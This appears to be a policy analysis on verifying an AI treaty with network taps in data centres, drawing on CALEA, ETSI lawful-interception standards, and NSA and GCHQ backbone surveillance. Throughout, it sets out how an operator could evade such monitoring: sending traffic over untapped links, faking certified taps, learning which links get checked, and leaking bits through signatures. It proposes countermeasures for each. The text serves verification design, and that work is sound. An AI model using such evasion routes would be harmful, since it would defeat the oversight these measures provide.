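In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to settle how CALEA applied to newer services. The FCC ruled in 2005 that the law covered broadband providers with their own network facilities and internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. The FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006) set out how both had to comply.

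Several of its rules respond directly to the trouble with telephone switches:

- **One deadline.** Every provider had to comply by 14 May 2007. The FCC refused to make the date depend on the completion of a standard or on a company's size, partly because criminals might move to networks with later deadlines.
- **Progress reports.** Providers had to tell the FCC what steps they were taking to be ready.
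- **Few extensions.** The FCC decided that it could not grant more time for equipment installed on or after 25 October 1998.
- **Costs.** Carriers generally had to pay for equipment installed after 1 January 1995. To shift the cost to the government, a carrier had to show that it had examined every possible solution and that each would cause significant difficulty or expense.
- **Enforcement.** The FCC asserted its own power to act against carriers, in addition to the courts' power.

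A carrier could hire an outside company to run its interceptions but remained responsible for the result. The FCC left technical standards to the industry and acknowledged that standards for newer kinds of broadband did not yet exist. It argued that a firm deadline would push manufacturers to develop equipment, which would especially help small carriers with little bargaining power. Setting a deadline before standards exist avoids years of waiting for a perfect standard, but it risks forcing companies to buy equipment that a later standard makes obsolete. A progress report is also weaker evidence than a test, because a carrier can describe its preparations truthfully and still have a tap that fails.

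### Retrofitting AI data centres

The case for building treaty taps into equipment depends on where the taps go. An operator could add a gateway at the edge of an existing building fairly cheaply, but tapping the copper links within a rack would require the manufacturer's cooperation. CALEA addressed a similar reliance on manufacturers by requiring them to supply interception features at a reasonable charge. A treaty would need comparable obligations for makers of AI chips and network switches, some of whom may be in countries outside the agreement.

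CALEA's treatment of old equipment would be a dangerous model for a treaty. Ten years after the cut-off date, about three-quarters of the five carriers' switches still predated it. AI operators probably replace chips much faster than telephone companies replaced switches, but if a treaty exempted existing data centres, old chips would become valuable because they were unmonitored. It would be safer to settle who pays for taps before the treaty takes effect, and to count a data centre without taps as untapped whether or not anyone has paid to install them.

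CALEA's ban on dictating designs would not carry over well to treaty taps either. A carrier could meet the law's requirements in its own way because the police only needed one subscriber's traffic. A verifier needs to know that data cannot leave by another route, so it must have some say in how the operator lays out the network.

### Counting buildings and counting taps

Large AI data centres should be easier to find than small telephone companies, because there are few of them and they need a lot of power and cooling. If the roughly 15 million high-end chips in Cankaya's estimate were all in sites with 200,000 chips each, there would be only 75 sites. In practice the chips are more scattered, but a list of the largest sites is still a much more manageable starting point than the FBI had.

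The advantage disappears for taps inside the buildings. Cankaya's internal taps would need about 58,600 optical switches to cover the same chips, about four times the number of wireline switches in the FBI's 2004 count. Each optical switch would serve many links, so the builders of a treaty system would need a very large number of taps in a small number of buildings.

The FCC lost track of carriers because states kept poor records, and small telephone companies had little reason to hide. By contrast, an operator planning to break a treaty would have strong reason to hide a site, or to declare most of its chips and keep the rest elsewhere. The inventory would therefore need evidence from sources other than the operator, such as chip makers' sales records and satellite images. It would also have to come before the mandate, or the parties could end up reporting a compliance rate, as the FBI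 did, without knowing the total it was based on.

### Proving that a tap works

A telephone switch could count as compliant for years without intercepting anything. The two refused features that would have reported a failed interception or delivery line would together have cost an estimated $40 million. Police could tolerate their absence because investigators listening to a suspect have some chance of noticing that the line has gone quiet, but a verifier would have reason to make these features among the first it demanded.

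The proposed AI taps have an advantage here because they run all the time, so the verifier notices if a gateway stops sending hashes. A steady stream of hashes does not prove that all traffic passes the tap, however, because an operator could route some around it. To check for this, the verifier could send requests to a chatbot as an ordinary customer, then challenge the hashes that should cover them. An operator that did not know which requests were tests would have to send all of them past the tap. This would work only for services open to the public. It could not check training or links that carry no customer traffic, and taps on those links would need physical inspection.

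### Agreeing on the standard

CALEA's original four-year deadline was unrealistic because it left ten months for software that took up to two years to develop. A treaty's deadline should probably start once the parties have agreed on a standard and tested a device that meets it. The FCC fixed the date first in 2006, which makes sense where a regulator can punish delay. Between rival states, however, a missed deadline might look like cheating even when the equipment wasn't ready.

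One carrier's representatives told the auditors that the FBI should have secured basic requirements first and added others later. Cankaya's plan to begin with taps at the edge and extend them inward takes the same approach. But missing features matter more under a treaty. Police could investigate many suspects without the punch list, but an operator that knows what the first version doesn't cover can do its forbidden work there. The parties would have to agree in advance on what the first version can and cannot prove.

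The safe harbour is the hardest part to transfer. It lets a company know when it has done enough, and AI operators would want the same assurance. But under CALEA the regulated industry wrote the standard, and the FCC could change it only after finding a deficiency. If a standard for treaty taps were flawed, an operator that followed it would be compliant even though the taps missed some traffic. The verifier would need a right to reopen the standard, with a limit on how often, so that operators could know whether they had complied. The Justice Department and the carriers took four years to settle such disputes even with a regulator and an appeal court, and a treaty would have to create its own body to resolve them.

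## How intercepted traffic travels from the network to the agency

CALEA set out what American carriers' equipment had to do and left the design to industry. For mobile networks, the main international design comes from 3GPP, a partnership of standards bodies that writes the specifications for 4G and 5G. ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI) architecture and functions* (2026), the July edition of that design, splits interception into separate parts, most of them inside the operator's network, and defines what passes between them. National law decides which parts of the standard each operator must follow.

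### One warrant from order to delivery

Suppose the police have a warrant for the texts and internet traffic of one 5G phone number.

1. The police send the warrant to the operator over handover interface 1, which can be an electronic link or a manual process. The warrant identifies the target, lists the services to intercept and specifies whether the police want metadata, content or both. It also gives a delivery address and a reference number that will label everything the operator delivers.
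2. The operator's administration function, which manages every interception on the network, sends out instructions over an internal interface called X1. The capture points receive the target's identifier. The mediation functions also receive the reference number and the police's address.
3. The suspect's phone connects. A capture point in the equipment that registers phones recognizes the identifier and records the event. When the phone opens an internet session, the equipment that sets up sessions records that as well, and tells a capture point in the packet-forwarding equipment which packets to copy.
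4. The capture points send metadata over interface X2 and content over interface X3. Each goes to its own mediation function, still inside the operator's network.
5. The mediation functions convert the material into the agreed format. They send metadata over handover interface 2 and content over handover interface 3 to the police's monitoring facility.

Another interface, X0, comes into use before any warrant arrives. Much of a modern mobile network is software that starts, moves and shuts down automatically, so new capture points can appear at any time. X0 gives each one its initial settings and helps establish that it is genuine. The operator has to configure and test the interception functions in each piece of equipment before it carries live traffic.

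Keeping metadata and content apart makes it easier to carry out a warrant that authorizes only one of them. The boundary still causes problems in some cases, such as digits dialled after a call connects. ETSI's *Lawful Interception requirements* (2026) requires operators to be able to extract these digits even for a warrant that covers only metadata, but also to be able to switch the feature off. The American court set aside the same feature in 2000, partly for privacy reasons.

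An optional fourth handover interface lets the mediation functions notify the agency when an interception starts, changes or stops. These notices resemble another feature from the American dispute, the message confirming that an interception still works, which the FCC refused. But they report only changes in the settings, so the agency would receive no notice over this interface if a correctly configured capture point broke down.

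### Who runs each part

The operator runs everything except the monitoring facility. Within the operator's network, ETSI's architecture spreads the sensitive information unevenly:

| Part | Who runs it | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Control function (the core of the administration function) | The operator's authorized staff, on dedicated equipment | Every warrant and target, and the master list of capture points |
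| Provisioning function (relays the control function's instructions) | The operator's authorized staff, sometimes on the main network | Details of interceptions in progress, but never the full target list |
| Capture point | The operator, inside or beside ordinary network equipment | The identifiers to look for, and the address of a mediation function |
| Mediation functions | The operator | The target's identifier, the warrant's reference number, the agency's address and the copied traffic |
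| Monitoring facility | The agency | Metadata, content or both, as the warrant allows |

Ordinary network equipment sends traffic to its capture point but must not be able to read anything from it. If the capture point is a program on a general-purpose computer, the operator has to keep target identifiers and encryption keys in a hardware enclave, a part of the processor that other software on the machine cannot read.

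According to the architecture standard, the target list is the most sensitive information in the system, and operators must choose where to store it. The simplest option is to copy the full list to every capture point so that each can identify targets immediately, but then anyone who breaks into one capture point gets the names of everyone under surveillance.

An operator can avoid this by keeping the full list only in the control function, but then a capture point has to send it a query for each phone that connects. The phone keeps connecting while the query is pending, so some events may go unrecorded. To prevent that, the operator can either delay every customer's connection until the reply arrives, or briefly store every phone's connection records and delete those that do not belong to a target. The second option is a small-scale version of the copying and filtering in bulk interception.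 The standard leaves the choice to the operator and describes the trade-off as unavoidable.

### What a message contains

Capture points send their output as a stream of small messages, in a format that ETSI's *Lawful Interception (LI); Internal Network Interfaces; Part 2* (2025) defines for both X2 and X3. Every message starts with a 40-byte header. Optional fields and the copied material follow. These are the most important fields:

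| Field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Task identifier | 16 bytes | Links the message to an interception that the operator set up over X1 |
| Correlation identifier | 8 bytes | Groups messages from the same call or session |
| Capture-point identifier | Varies | Shows which capture point in a piece of equipment made the copy |
| Sequence number | 4 bytes | Counts messages, so that the receiver can notice a gap |
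| Timestamp | 8 bytes | Gives the time of capture in seconds and nanoseconds |
| Payload | Varies | Contains the copied packet or a record of an event |

The capture-point identifier, sequence number and timestamp are optional in the format, but other rules can make them compulsory. ETSI's requirements call for operators to timestamp material at the capture point and to be able to tell the agency which capture point it came from.

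This labelling takes up capacity. Each optional field needs four extra bytes to describe its type and length. With those included, the header, sequence number and timestamp come to 60 bytes, which adds 4% to a full-sized 1,500-byte packet but 30% to a 200-byte packet. An operator therefore needs a delivery link with somewhat more capacity than the copied traffic alone would require.

Sequence numbers start at zero for each session at each capture point, with separate counts for metadata and content. If a mediation function receives messages 41, 42 and 44 in one of these sequences, it can tell that message 43 is missing, but it cannot use the numbers to recover it. The interface standard requires a way to detect losses because the material is expected to serve as evidence in court. It leaves buffering and retransmission to other standards and national rules.

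Timestamps have nanosecond precision, but according to the interface standard they will generally not be enough to put packets from different pieces of equipment back in order. The standard does not assume that the clocks at different capture points agree. The requirements standard calls for operators to use a trusted time source for all interception functions, which helps, but the operator chooses and runs that source.

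### Securing the link

The X2 and X3 links carry private conversations and the identifiers of people under surveillance, so an intruder on either of them could learn a great deal. ETSI's interface standard tells designers to assume that the network between a capture point and a mediation function is untrusted, even though it belongs to the operator. It sets several rules:

- **Authentication.** Both ends must prove their identity with digital certificates before they exchange anything, so a false mediation function cannot collect the traffic and a false capture point cannot plant evidence.
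- **Integrity.** The link must detect any change to a message. This protection is compulsory.
- **Confidentiality and replay.** The link encrypts messages and rejects old ones that an attacker has recorded and sent again.
- **A dedicated interface.** Interception has its own physical interface, and designers should as far as possible keep weaknesses in the equipment's other connections from affecting it.

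The default way to meet most of these rules is TLS, the protocol that also secures ordinary websites. An authority inside the operator's own administration function issues the certificates. A valid certificate therefore shows that the operator vouches for a capture point, which is enough for an agency that trusts the operator.

The standard also assumes that the computers at each end are secure, and encrypting the link cannot make up for a compromised capture point. Common rules for checking the security of these computers have taken longer to develop. In January 2026, 3GPP was still drafting a security assurance specification for interception systems (3GPP, 2026).

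### Three minutes without an answer

A connection can stay open after the software at the far end has stopped working. To detect this, a capture point sends a short message called a keepalive, by default at least every 60 seconds, and the mediation function must answer with the same sequence number. If no answer arrives within the default limit of 180 seconds, the capture point drops the connection, tries to reconnect and reports an error to the administration function over X1.

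A lot of data can go missing in 180 seconds. A full 100 Gb/s link carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, so the total is

100 Gb/s × 180 s ÷ 8 = 2,250 GB, or 2.25 TB

If the mediation function fails just after answering a keepalive and the capture point cannot buffer its output, all of this traffic could be lost. Losses continue after the disconnection until the capture point reconnects.

This is a worst case, because a single suspect is unlikely to fill such a link. Someone watching a video at 10 megabits per second would generate only 225 megabytes in the same time, which a capture point could easily store. The 2.25 TB figure matters for a tap that copies the whole link. According to the interface standard, capture points may run on equipment with little spare capacity, and 2.25 TB is far more than such equipment could be expected to hold in memory.

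Operators can shorten the timeout to as little as one second, which would reduce the amount at risk to 12.5 gigabytes. But a mediation function that was busy but still working might then miss the deadline, and the capture point would keep disconnecting needlessly. ETSI's architecture offers another partial remedy, an optional collector near the packet-forwarding equipment. It gathers content from many capture points before passing it on, and operators can give it more memory and faster connections than the forwarding equipment has.

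### Traffic that the capture point never saw

ETSI's interface standard limits error detection on X3 to losses "only across the interface in question". The receiver can use the sequence numbers to check whether everything the capture point sent has arrived, but not whether the capture point captured everything it should have.

In 5G networks, a single internet session can split between two pieces of forwarding equipment, each with its own connection to the outside network. The operator can copy the packets before they split, or put a capture point on each branch. If it activates a capture point on only one branch, it will miss the traffic on the other. The mediation function would still receive an unbroken series of numbers from the first branch, so the interception would look complete.

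A capture point can also miss a whole session, so the count never starts and there is no gap to find. An overloaded capture point can drop packets before numbering them. Even a loss on the link itself may go unnoticed if it affects the last few messages of a session, because a gap appears only when a later number arrives.

According to the architecture standard, most countries legally require operators to intercept all of a target's communications, and ETSI's requirements include this too. The same requirements forbid intercepting anyone else's communications, so an operator cannot copy extra traffic to make sure nothing is missed. None of the interfaces measures whether interception is complete. An annex to the requirements standard recommends auditing but leaves the method to each country. An operator could intercept one of its own phones and compare what the phone sent with what the monitoring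 facility received. This would test the whole chain, but only for that phone and the services it used.

### Keeping the interception secret

The target must not be able to notice an interception before, during or after it happens. ETSI also requires that interceptions be hidden from the operator's other customers, its unauthorized staff, other operators and other countries. Automated systems that help run the network, including AI systems, must not be able to detect an interception either. Other agencies must not find out, so two police forces can intercept the same phone without either knowing about the other's interception.

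Many details of the architecture help keep interception secret. Network equipment cannot read the data in its own capture point. The administration function can create a mediation function that is hidden from the operator's general management software. Every phone's connection is delayed while a capture point checks the target list, which has the side effect that a target's phone connects no more slowly than anyone else's.

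A failure of the interception equipment must also leave everyone's service unaffected. If a capture point breaks, the suspect's call continues and the police lose their copy. Engineers call this failing open. This is sensible for a telephone network, where interrupted service could alert the suspect and might stop somebody else from calling an ambulance.

However, secrecy makes faults harder to find. The engineers who run the network are well placed to notice equipment behaving strangely, but most are not allowed to know about the interceptions. The authorized staff have to rely largely on the interception system's own error reports and logs. The requirements call for a way to detect tampering with those logs, such as hashing, but the operator decides which events to log and how long to keep the records.

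### The same chain under a treaty

A treaty tap could copy several parts of this chain directly. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose already has something like a dedicated X3 interface, the single optical fibre that carries hashes to the verifier. Sequence numbers would let the verifier detect hashes lost in transit. ETSI's four-byte counter would be rather small, because it returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages. On a full 100 Gb/s link with 200-byte packets, a tap that numbered every packet would reach that limit in 69 seconds. Numbering one hash for every 150 packets would extend this to almost three hours, and a longer counter would add little overhead.

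Lost connections would be much easier to handle with hashes than with the traffic itself, because hashes are small. With one hash of 32 bytes, a common length, for every 150 packets, the same full link would produce about 13 MB of hashes per second, or 2.4 GB in 180 seconds. Timestamps and signatures would add to this, but the total would still fit in ordinary memory, whereas a buffer for the traffic would need 2.25 TB.

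The keepalive would need some changes for treaty use. In a telephone network, the capture point reports a failure to the operator's own administration function. Under a treaty, this would let a cheating operator learn of the failure first and decide how to respond, so the alarm has to reach the verifier directly. The operator might object to the verifier's replies, because they could carry hidden commands into the tap. A one-way signal would satisfy both sides. The tap could send a short message every second, even when there was no traffic, and the verifier would treat a missing message as a fault.

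Authentication also carries over to treaty taps, provided the operator does not control the certificates. An operator that could certify its own capture points, as telephone companies do, could also certify a fake tap that hashed invented traffic. The verifier would therefore have to certify the hashing device, and inspectors would have to confirm that the certified device was the one on the cable.

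The encryption used on lawful interception links would not suit a treaty tap, because the operator has to be able to read the hashes on their way to the verifier. Signatures could also leak data, because many kinds include a random number, and a dishonest tap could choose that number to secretly send a few bits with each hash. A signature method that allows only one valid signature per message would prevent this.

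Treaty taps can avoid much of the uncertainty about clocks. In the gateway design, the operator's splitter gives the operator a copy of each hash at almost the same time as the verifier receives it. Each side can record the time on its own clock, so neither has to trust the other's.

#### Control and selection

The administration function is the part of the telephone system least suited to a treaty. It lets the operator decide which capture points to activate, keep the only master list of them, issue their certificates and set the rules for their logs. An AI operator, as the party being checked, could use the same powers to switch off an important tap and report no problems. Each side would need its own copy of the list of taps and the log of changes, and both should have to agree to any change in the settings.

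Such a rule would matter more if taps could also send data. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps with a channel for uploading data might check what fills most of a cluster's memory at a given moment, for example random data or a declared model. Interception systems copy traffic without writing anything to the target's equipment. A tap that could write data would give the verifier stronger evidence, but it would also give the operator a much better reason to fear sabotage.

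Treaty taps do not select by target, so they need no target list and nobody has to decide where to keep one. They also need much less secrecy, but the operator still must not learn in advance which hashes the verifier will challenge or which internal link the equipment will record next, or it could behave honestly only when checked. These choices are much easier to keep secret than a target list, because the parties can generate each one at random just before they need it.

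#### When a tap fails

The rule that interception functions must be tested before equipment goes live would be valuable in a data centre. A treaty could forbid the operator to connect a new group of chips until the verifier had seen the group's tap pass a test, which would avoid repeating the problem of untapped switches under CALEA.

The rule that taps should fail open would be dangerous, though, because an operator could cause a breakdown that stopped a gateway from hashing and then send out any data it liked. If the gateway blocked all traffic instead, a fault in a device that the verifier trusts, or sabotage of it, could take a rival's data centre offline.

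When only the fibre to the verifier is down, the gateway can keep hashing, buffer the results and send them later. An hour of hashes from a full 100 Gb/s link would take up about 48 gigabytes. When the hashing fails, the gateway should block traffic, and the operator should be able to move that traffic to a spare gateway that both sides have already inspected. At a site with many gateways, keeping a few in reserve would add little to the cost.

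## How agencies tap backbone links and choose what to examine

An intelligence agency that taps the internet's backbone has to discard nearly everything it receives. It copies the light in a fibre, chooses which bearers to process, filters out traffic it does not want or may not keep, runs search terms over the rest, and lets analysts open a small part of what matches. Each step saves money or protects privacy, but can also discard messages the agency needed.

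### A splitter in San Francisco

One of the best-documented backbone taps was in an AT&T building at 611 Folsom Street in San Francisco. Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, described it to a court in 2006, and J. Scott Marcus, a former FCC adviser on internet technology, gave expert evidence. According to a summary of their testimony by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, a splitter copied the traffic on AT&T's peering links, which connect its network to those of other companies. One copy continued to its destination, while the other went to room 641A, which the National Security Agency (NSA) controlled and which held equipment well suited to analysing large volumes of data.

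Reid (2018), in *Brian Reid declaration*, gave expert evidence for internet users in a later case. He thought it very likely that their messages had passed through the site at least once in 17 years, and that the splitters had copied them along with everything else on those fibres. This is a modest claim for such a long period, but traffic takes many routes, and a message between two AT&T customers, for example, might never cross a peering link.

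The testimony is better evidence of how the equipment was wired than of what the NSA did with its copy of the traffic, because equipment being suitable for surveillance doesn't show which messages anyone kept.

In another lawsuit, brought by the Wikimedia Foundation, experts disagreed about whether the NSA needs to copy all the traffic on a link. Bradner, in *Second Bradner Declaration*, argued for Wikimedia that the agency probably copies, reassembles and scans every packet on an international link it monitors. Schulzrinne (2019), in *Second Schulzrinne Declaration*, replied for the Justice Department that the agency could instead use port mirroring with a whitelist or blacklist, so that the carrier's equipment copies only packets with certain addresses, or all packets except those with certain addresses. Bradner found this implausible and said, among other problems, that others could probe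 such a filter for blind spots. The public record does not settle which method the NSA uses.

### What Upstream let through

The NSA calls its backbone interception under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act "Upstream" collection. Section 702, which Congress passed in 2008, let agencies target foreigners outside the United States without a separate court order for each one. The July 2014 *Section 702 report* by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a federal watchdog, describes two screens that traffic had to pass before it entered a government database. The first tried to remove messages with both ends inside the United States, for instance by checking IP addresses. The second kept only traffic containing a selector, such as a target's email address. Ordinary words and people's names did not qualify as selectors.

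Both screens let unwanted messages through. The first relied on IP addresses, which are an unreliable guide to where people are because a message between two Americans can pass through a server abroad. The second also matched selectors in the content of messages, as the NSA told the surveillance court in 2011, according to the national security blog emptywheel. If one American emailed a target's address to another, Upstream could collect the message even though the target had neither sent nor received it. The NSA called these messages "about" communications.

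This problem was worse when an internet service sent several messages, such as the contents of an inbox, as a single transaction. Upstream could not always separate them, so one match could bring in the whole transaction, including messages between people with no connection to the target.

To measure the problem, the NSA reviewed by hand a random sample of 50,440 of the roughly 13.25 million transactions that Upstream had collected in six months. The review concentrated on bundles. When Judge John Bates of the surveillance court asked for a similar count of single messages, the agency refused, according to emptywheel. Bates himself estimated that Upstream collected about 46,000 entirely domestic communications a year that its filter should have excluded. At the rate of collection in the sample period, that is less than 0.2% of transactions.

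In 2017 the NSA announced that Upstream would stop collecting messages that were solely "about" a target and collect only those to or from the target. The agency did this to make fewer mistakes, but it gave up some intelligence, because a conversation about a target between two unknown people may be exactly what an investigator wants.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but existing court authorizations remain valid until their own expiry dates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The court reportedly gave a one-year authorization in March, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*. After that date, without a new law, the government would generally need an individual court order for each target.

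ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), from the office that oversees American intelligence agencies, estimates that section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024. These targets include people whose messages the agencies obtain directly from email and other internet companies, so the figure does not measure the size of Upstream, the part of the program that collects from backbone links.

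Congress has been considering whether to restore the law through the annual defence bill, but had not decided as of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Much of the argument is about whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' messages, as civil liberties groups want. By the FBI's own count, its searches of this kind fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, even as the number of targets grew. Rules about searching can evidently reduce one kind of intrusion without reducing collection.

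### Britain's three stages of selection

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament's *Privacy and Security* (2015) gives an unusually detailed account of how Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, chooses which links to tap. The report responded to allegations, after Edward Snowden's leaks, that GCHQ was collecting everything on the internet. At the time, about 100,000 bearers made up the internet's core, each carrying up to 10 Gb/s. GCHQ could reach only a small percentage of them. It lacked the equipment, money and analysts to process all of those, so it used only a fraction of them at any one time.

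The committee removed the percentages from the published version, which makes "small" hard to judge. A hypothetical one percent would be 1,000 bearers carrying up to 1.25 terabytes per second. The committee thought the volume was large enough to justify the word "bulk".

Selection has three stages:

1. **Choosing links.** GCHQ surveys bearers for a few seconds or minutes at a time to learn what they carry, then picks those with the most intelligence value. About 40% of the links within its reach entered or left the United Kingdom, and the rest were entirely overseas.
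2. **Choosing what to collect.** Computers compare the traffic with selectors or more complicated rules and discard what does not match.
3. **Choosing what to examine.** Analysts decide which of the collected items to open.

The committee described two major systems for the second and third stages.

| | Simple selectors | Complex searches |
|---|---|---|
| Bearers covered | All those that GCHQ has chosen to process | A much smaller set, judged most likely to carry something of interest |
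| What the computer looks for | Identifiers that belong to known targets | Combinations of, for example, three or four criteria |
| What it discards at once | Everything that does not match | Most traffic, under a set of selection rules |
| What analysts can open | Any match, although they have time for only a small share | Only items on the list of search results |

Using several criteria together reduces false matches. A search for one common feature might return thousands of innocent people, few of whom would have three or four suspicious features at once. But requiring that many also excludes a plotter who has only two. Simple selectors also miss people, because they can find only targets the agency already knows about or people in contact with them.

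Agencies could not read all the messages they collected, even those of known targets. Most of what the simple selectors collected went unopened, so buying more taps would not necessarily have produced more intelligence.

### What the method yielded

The committee was surprised to learn that GCHQ got most of the value of bulk interception from metadata and other information about messages rather than from reading them. This information can reveal a new member of a known group, or a pattern that points to someone unknown to the agency. The committee concluded from classified examples that bulk interception had exposed threats that would otherwise have gone undetected.

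In 2016 David Anderson, then the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, led a more thorough review with a small team that had access to secret material. His *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* found a proven operational case for bulk interception in fields including counter-terrorism, cyber-defence and the investigation of child sexual exploitation. The team judged that alternatives such as informants and targeted interception would often be slower, more dangerous or less effective.

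The American government makes a similar case, saying that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702 (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). This figure is weaker evidence for backbone tapping than it sounds, because it combines Upstream collection with messages that internet companies hand over directly. It also does not show how many items the briefing would have lost without section 702.

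Anderson's findings are stronger, because his team could question the agencies and examine documents behind their claims. The evidence still consists largely of successes, because agencies can document plots they found through intercepted messages, but not plots that crossed an untapped bearer and never came to light. Those successes may be enough for an agency trying to justify the programme.

### Legal limits

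Privacy campaigners told the British committee that collecting messages in bulk was an intrusion even if only machines processed them. In *Big Brother Watch*, the European Court of Human Rights divided bulk interception into four stages: initial collection, the use of selectors, examination by analysts, and later storage and use. The court reasoned that the right to private life applies at every stage, but that the intrusion grows as the process moves towards a person reading a message.

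The court therefore asked for "end-to-end safeguards". An agency has to assess at each stage whether its actions are necessary and proportionate. A body independent of the government has to authorize the interception at the outset, and independent supervisors must be able to review what happened afterwards. The British system, under the law then in force, failed in three ways:

- A minister authorized the interception, without independent approval.
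- The application for a warrant did not have to identify the kinds of selectors that the agency would use.
- Analysts did not need prior internal approval to use a selector linked to an identifiable person.

By the time of the judgment, Britain had passed a law requiring a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's decision to issue a bulk warrant.

Germany has also tried to limit the volume of collection. A 2021 reform of the law on its foreign intelligence service, the BND, capped the agency's bulk collection abroad at 30% of existing telecommunications networks. The cap is easy to understand but may not restrict much, because the agency can pick the most useful 30% and networks have a lot of spare capacity.

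A cap on coverage has to specify what the percentage is measured against, as a crude comparison using the British committee's figures shows. The committee cited an estimate that internet users transferred about 1.57 million gigabytes a minute, or 210 terabits per second. If all 100,000 bearers could each carry 10 gigabits per second, their total capacity was 1,000 terabits per second. A cap of 30% of that capacity, or 300 terabits per second, would have been larger than all the estimated traffic. The comparison is crude because a message may cross several bearers and use capacity on each.

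### Finding leads and proving absence

An intelligence agency can benefit from examining only a fraction of the traffic. If GCHQ processes one bearer in a hundred and finds a plot, the tap was worthwhile regardless of what the other ninety-nine carried. But a verifier has to support the claim that no undeclared work ran, and traffic from the most promising links can support that claim only for those links.

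Suppose a verifier taps 99 of a data centre's 100 external links. That coverage would be excellent for an intelligence agency, but a cheating operator would use the remaining link, and at 10 Gb/s it could send out a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. The operator has to know which link is untapped, but it can easily find that out in its own building. Most of GCHQ's targets, by contrast, do not know which bearers carry their messages and have little control over the route.

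More challenges would not help, because an untapped link produces no records to challenge.

#### Choosing at random

GCHQ and a verifier of internal links can both reach more links than they have the capacity to record. GCHQ judges which links to record from what it knows about the traffic, while Cankaya's proposed optical switch would select the verifier's links at random.

The difference matters because the operator can learn how a verifier makes its judgements. In a data centre with 200 internal links, a verifier might have enough equipment to record 20 of them. If it always records the 20 that seem most suspicious, the operator can run a secret job across the other 180 and never be caught. A verifier with only one recorder would do better by switching it to a random link every second. A secret job that used just one link would then have a 26% chance of being recorded at least once within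 a minute, and a 95% chance within ten minutes.

This calculation assumes that a splitter feeds every link to the switch, that the operator cannot see which link the switch has chosen, and that one second of traffic is enough to recognize the job. The last assumption may fail if the job transmits only in short bursts. Even so, random choice leaves no link permanently unexamined, and the chance of detection grows the longer the cheating continues.

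GCHQ's brief surveys of bearers are the nearest thing to this in British practice. The agency uses them to decide where to look longer, and a verifier could do the same. A suspicious power reading or a whistleblower's report would be a good reason to record one link for a whole day. But the verifier should keep these directed checks separate from the random ones when estimating how much of the traffic is honest, because extra checks on suspicious links could make the operator look worse than it is, and those on links wrongly judged important could make it look better.

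#### Filtering after the hash

Bulk interception discards most traffic before anyone knows whether it mattered, and the agency cannot retrieve it from its own system later. Agencies keep their selectors secret, which makes it harder for people to avoid selection. A treaty tap cannot rely on secrecy, because the operator will have inspected the device and will probably know its rules. If the tap ignored short messages, the operator could split a forbidden transfer into short ones.

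The gateway avoids this because the verifier chooses what to examine only after the tap has hashed everything. Internal taps have less of this protection because they record only the moments the switch selects. This is another reason to use a random switch rather than a filter that looks for suspicious traffic.

The gateway can bundle messages much as Upstream does. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, one hash covers all of one chatbot answer and the beginning of another. A verifier that challenges the hash because of the first answer will also bring the second customer's conversation into the secure cluster. This is less harmful than Upstream's bundling, because the cluster is supposed to release only a verdict and no analyst reads the messages. Operators could reduce the harm further by ending each hash where an answer ends, as long as very short answers still get enough padding to stop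 the verifier from guessing their contents.

The European Court's distinction between stages would be useful here too. A random challenge should not need separate approval, because it does not single anybody out. A directed challenge might need approval, for example if a verifier asks for all of a foreign ministry employee's conversations. The parties could require an independent panel to approve such requests, as the court required prior approval for selectors tied to individuals.

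#### Fewer links at the edge

Monitoring all traffic is unrealistic for the internet but may be achievable at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya estimated that a site with 200,000 GPUs would carry 600 Gb/s of chatbot traffic, enough to fill six 100 Gb/s links. A more cautious version of the estimate assumes 100 times as much traffic, which would fill 600 links. GCHQ, by contrast, faced 100,000 bearers. It could not reach most of them, and it could not process most of the rest.

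Unlike GCHQ, which has to accept the internet as other people built it, the parties to a treaty can also change the network they monitor. They could require a data centre to send all its outside traffic through a few gateways and disconnect the other cables. The verifier would then need to process a known set of links, and inspectors could concentrate on looking for extra ones, though this advantage largely disappears inside the building.

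A cap on coverage like Germany's would defeat this arrangement, since an operator could send forbidden traffic over the untapped links. Operators would still want some limit on intrusion, and a cap on the number of challenges would serve them better. Since a large site needs no more challenges than a small one, a treaty could require taps on every outside link while limiting the verifier to examining a few thousand records a month. Directed challenges could have a separate, much smaller allowance, so that the verifier could not use its random checks to target records that interested its spies.

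## What can be recorded at 100 Gb/s and above

Recording one direction of a full 100 Gb/s link takes 12.5 GB of storage a second, or 45 TB an hour and 1,080 TB a day. The other direction can take as much again. GL's *Introducing 400 Gbps Duplex Wirespeed Packet Capture and Storage* advertises a recorder for 400 Gb/s links with up to 240 TB of storage. If both directions of such a link were full, 240 TB would last 40 minutes.

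An encrypted transfer averaged 76.63 Gb/s in a test described in *End-to-End Data Movement* (2025). At that speed, a day's recording of one direction of a fully loaded 100 Gb/s link would take about 31 hours to send, so a remote archive would fall further behind every day.

Real links are rarely full. *XNET* (Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) reports 16 days of monitoring on a 100 Gb/s link between a large academic network and the internet. Average traffic ranged from 7 to 25 Gb/s depending on the time of day, but the peak was 87 Gb/s. A recorder's storage can be sized for the average traffic, but it must be fast enough for the peak, or it will drop packets when the network is busiest.

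A recorder has to keep up with the number of packets as well as the number of bytes. *Count-Min sketches for Telemetry* (2024) cites measurements from a Polish university campus where the average packet was 870.6 bytes. At that size, a full 100 Gb/s link delivers about 14 million packets per second, which leaves 70 billionths of a second to timestamp and store each one.

### What each saving gives up

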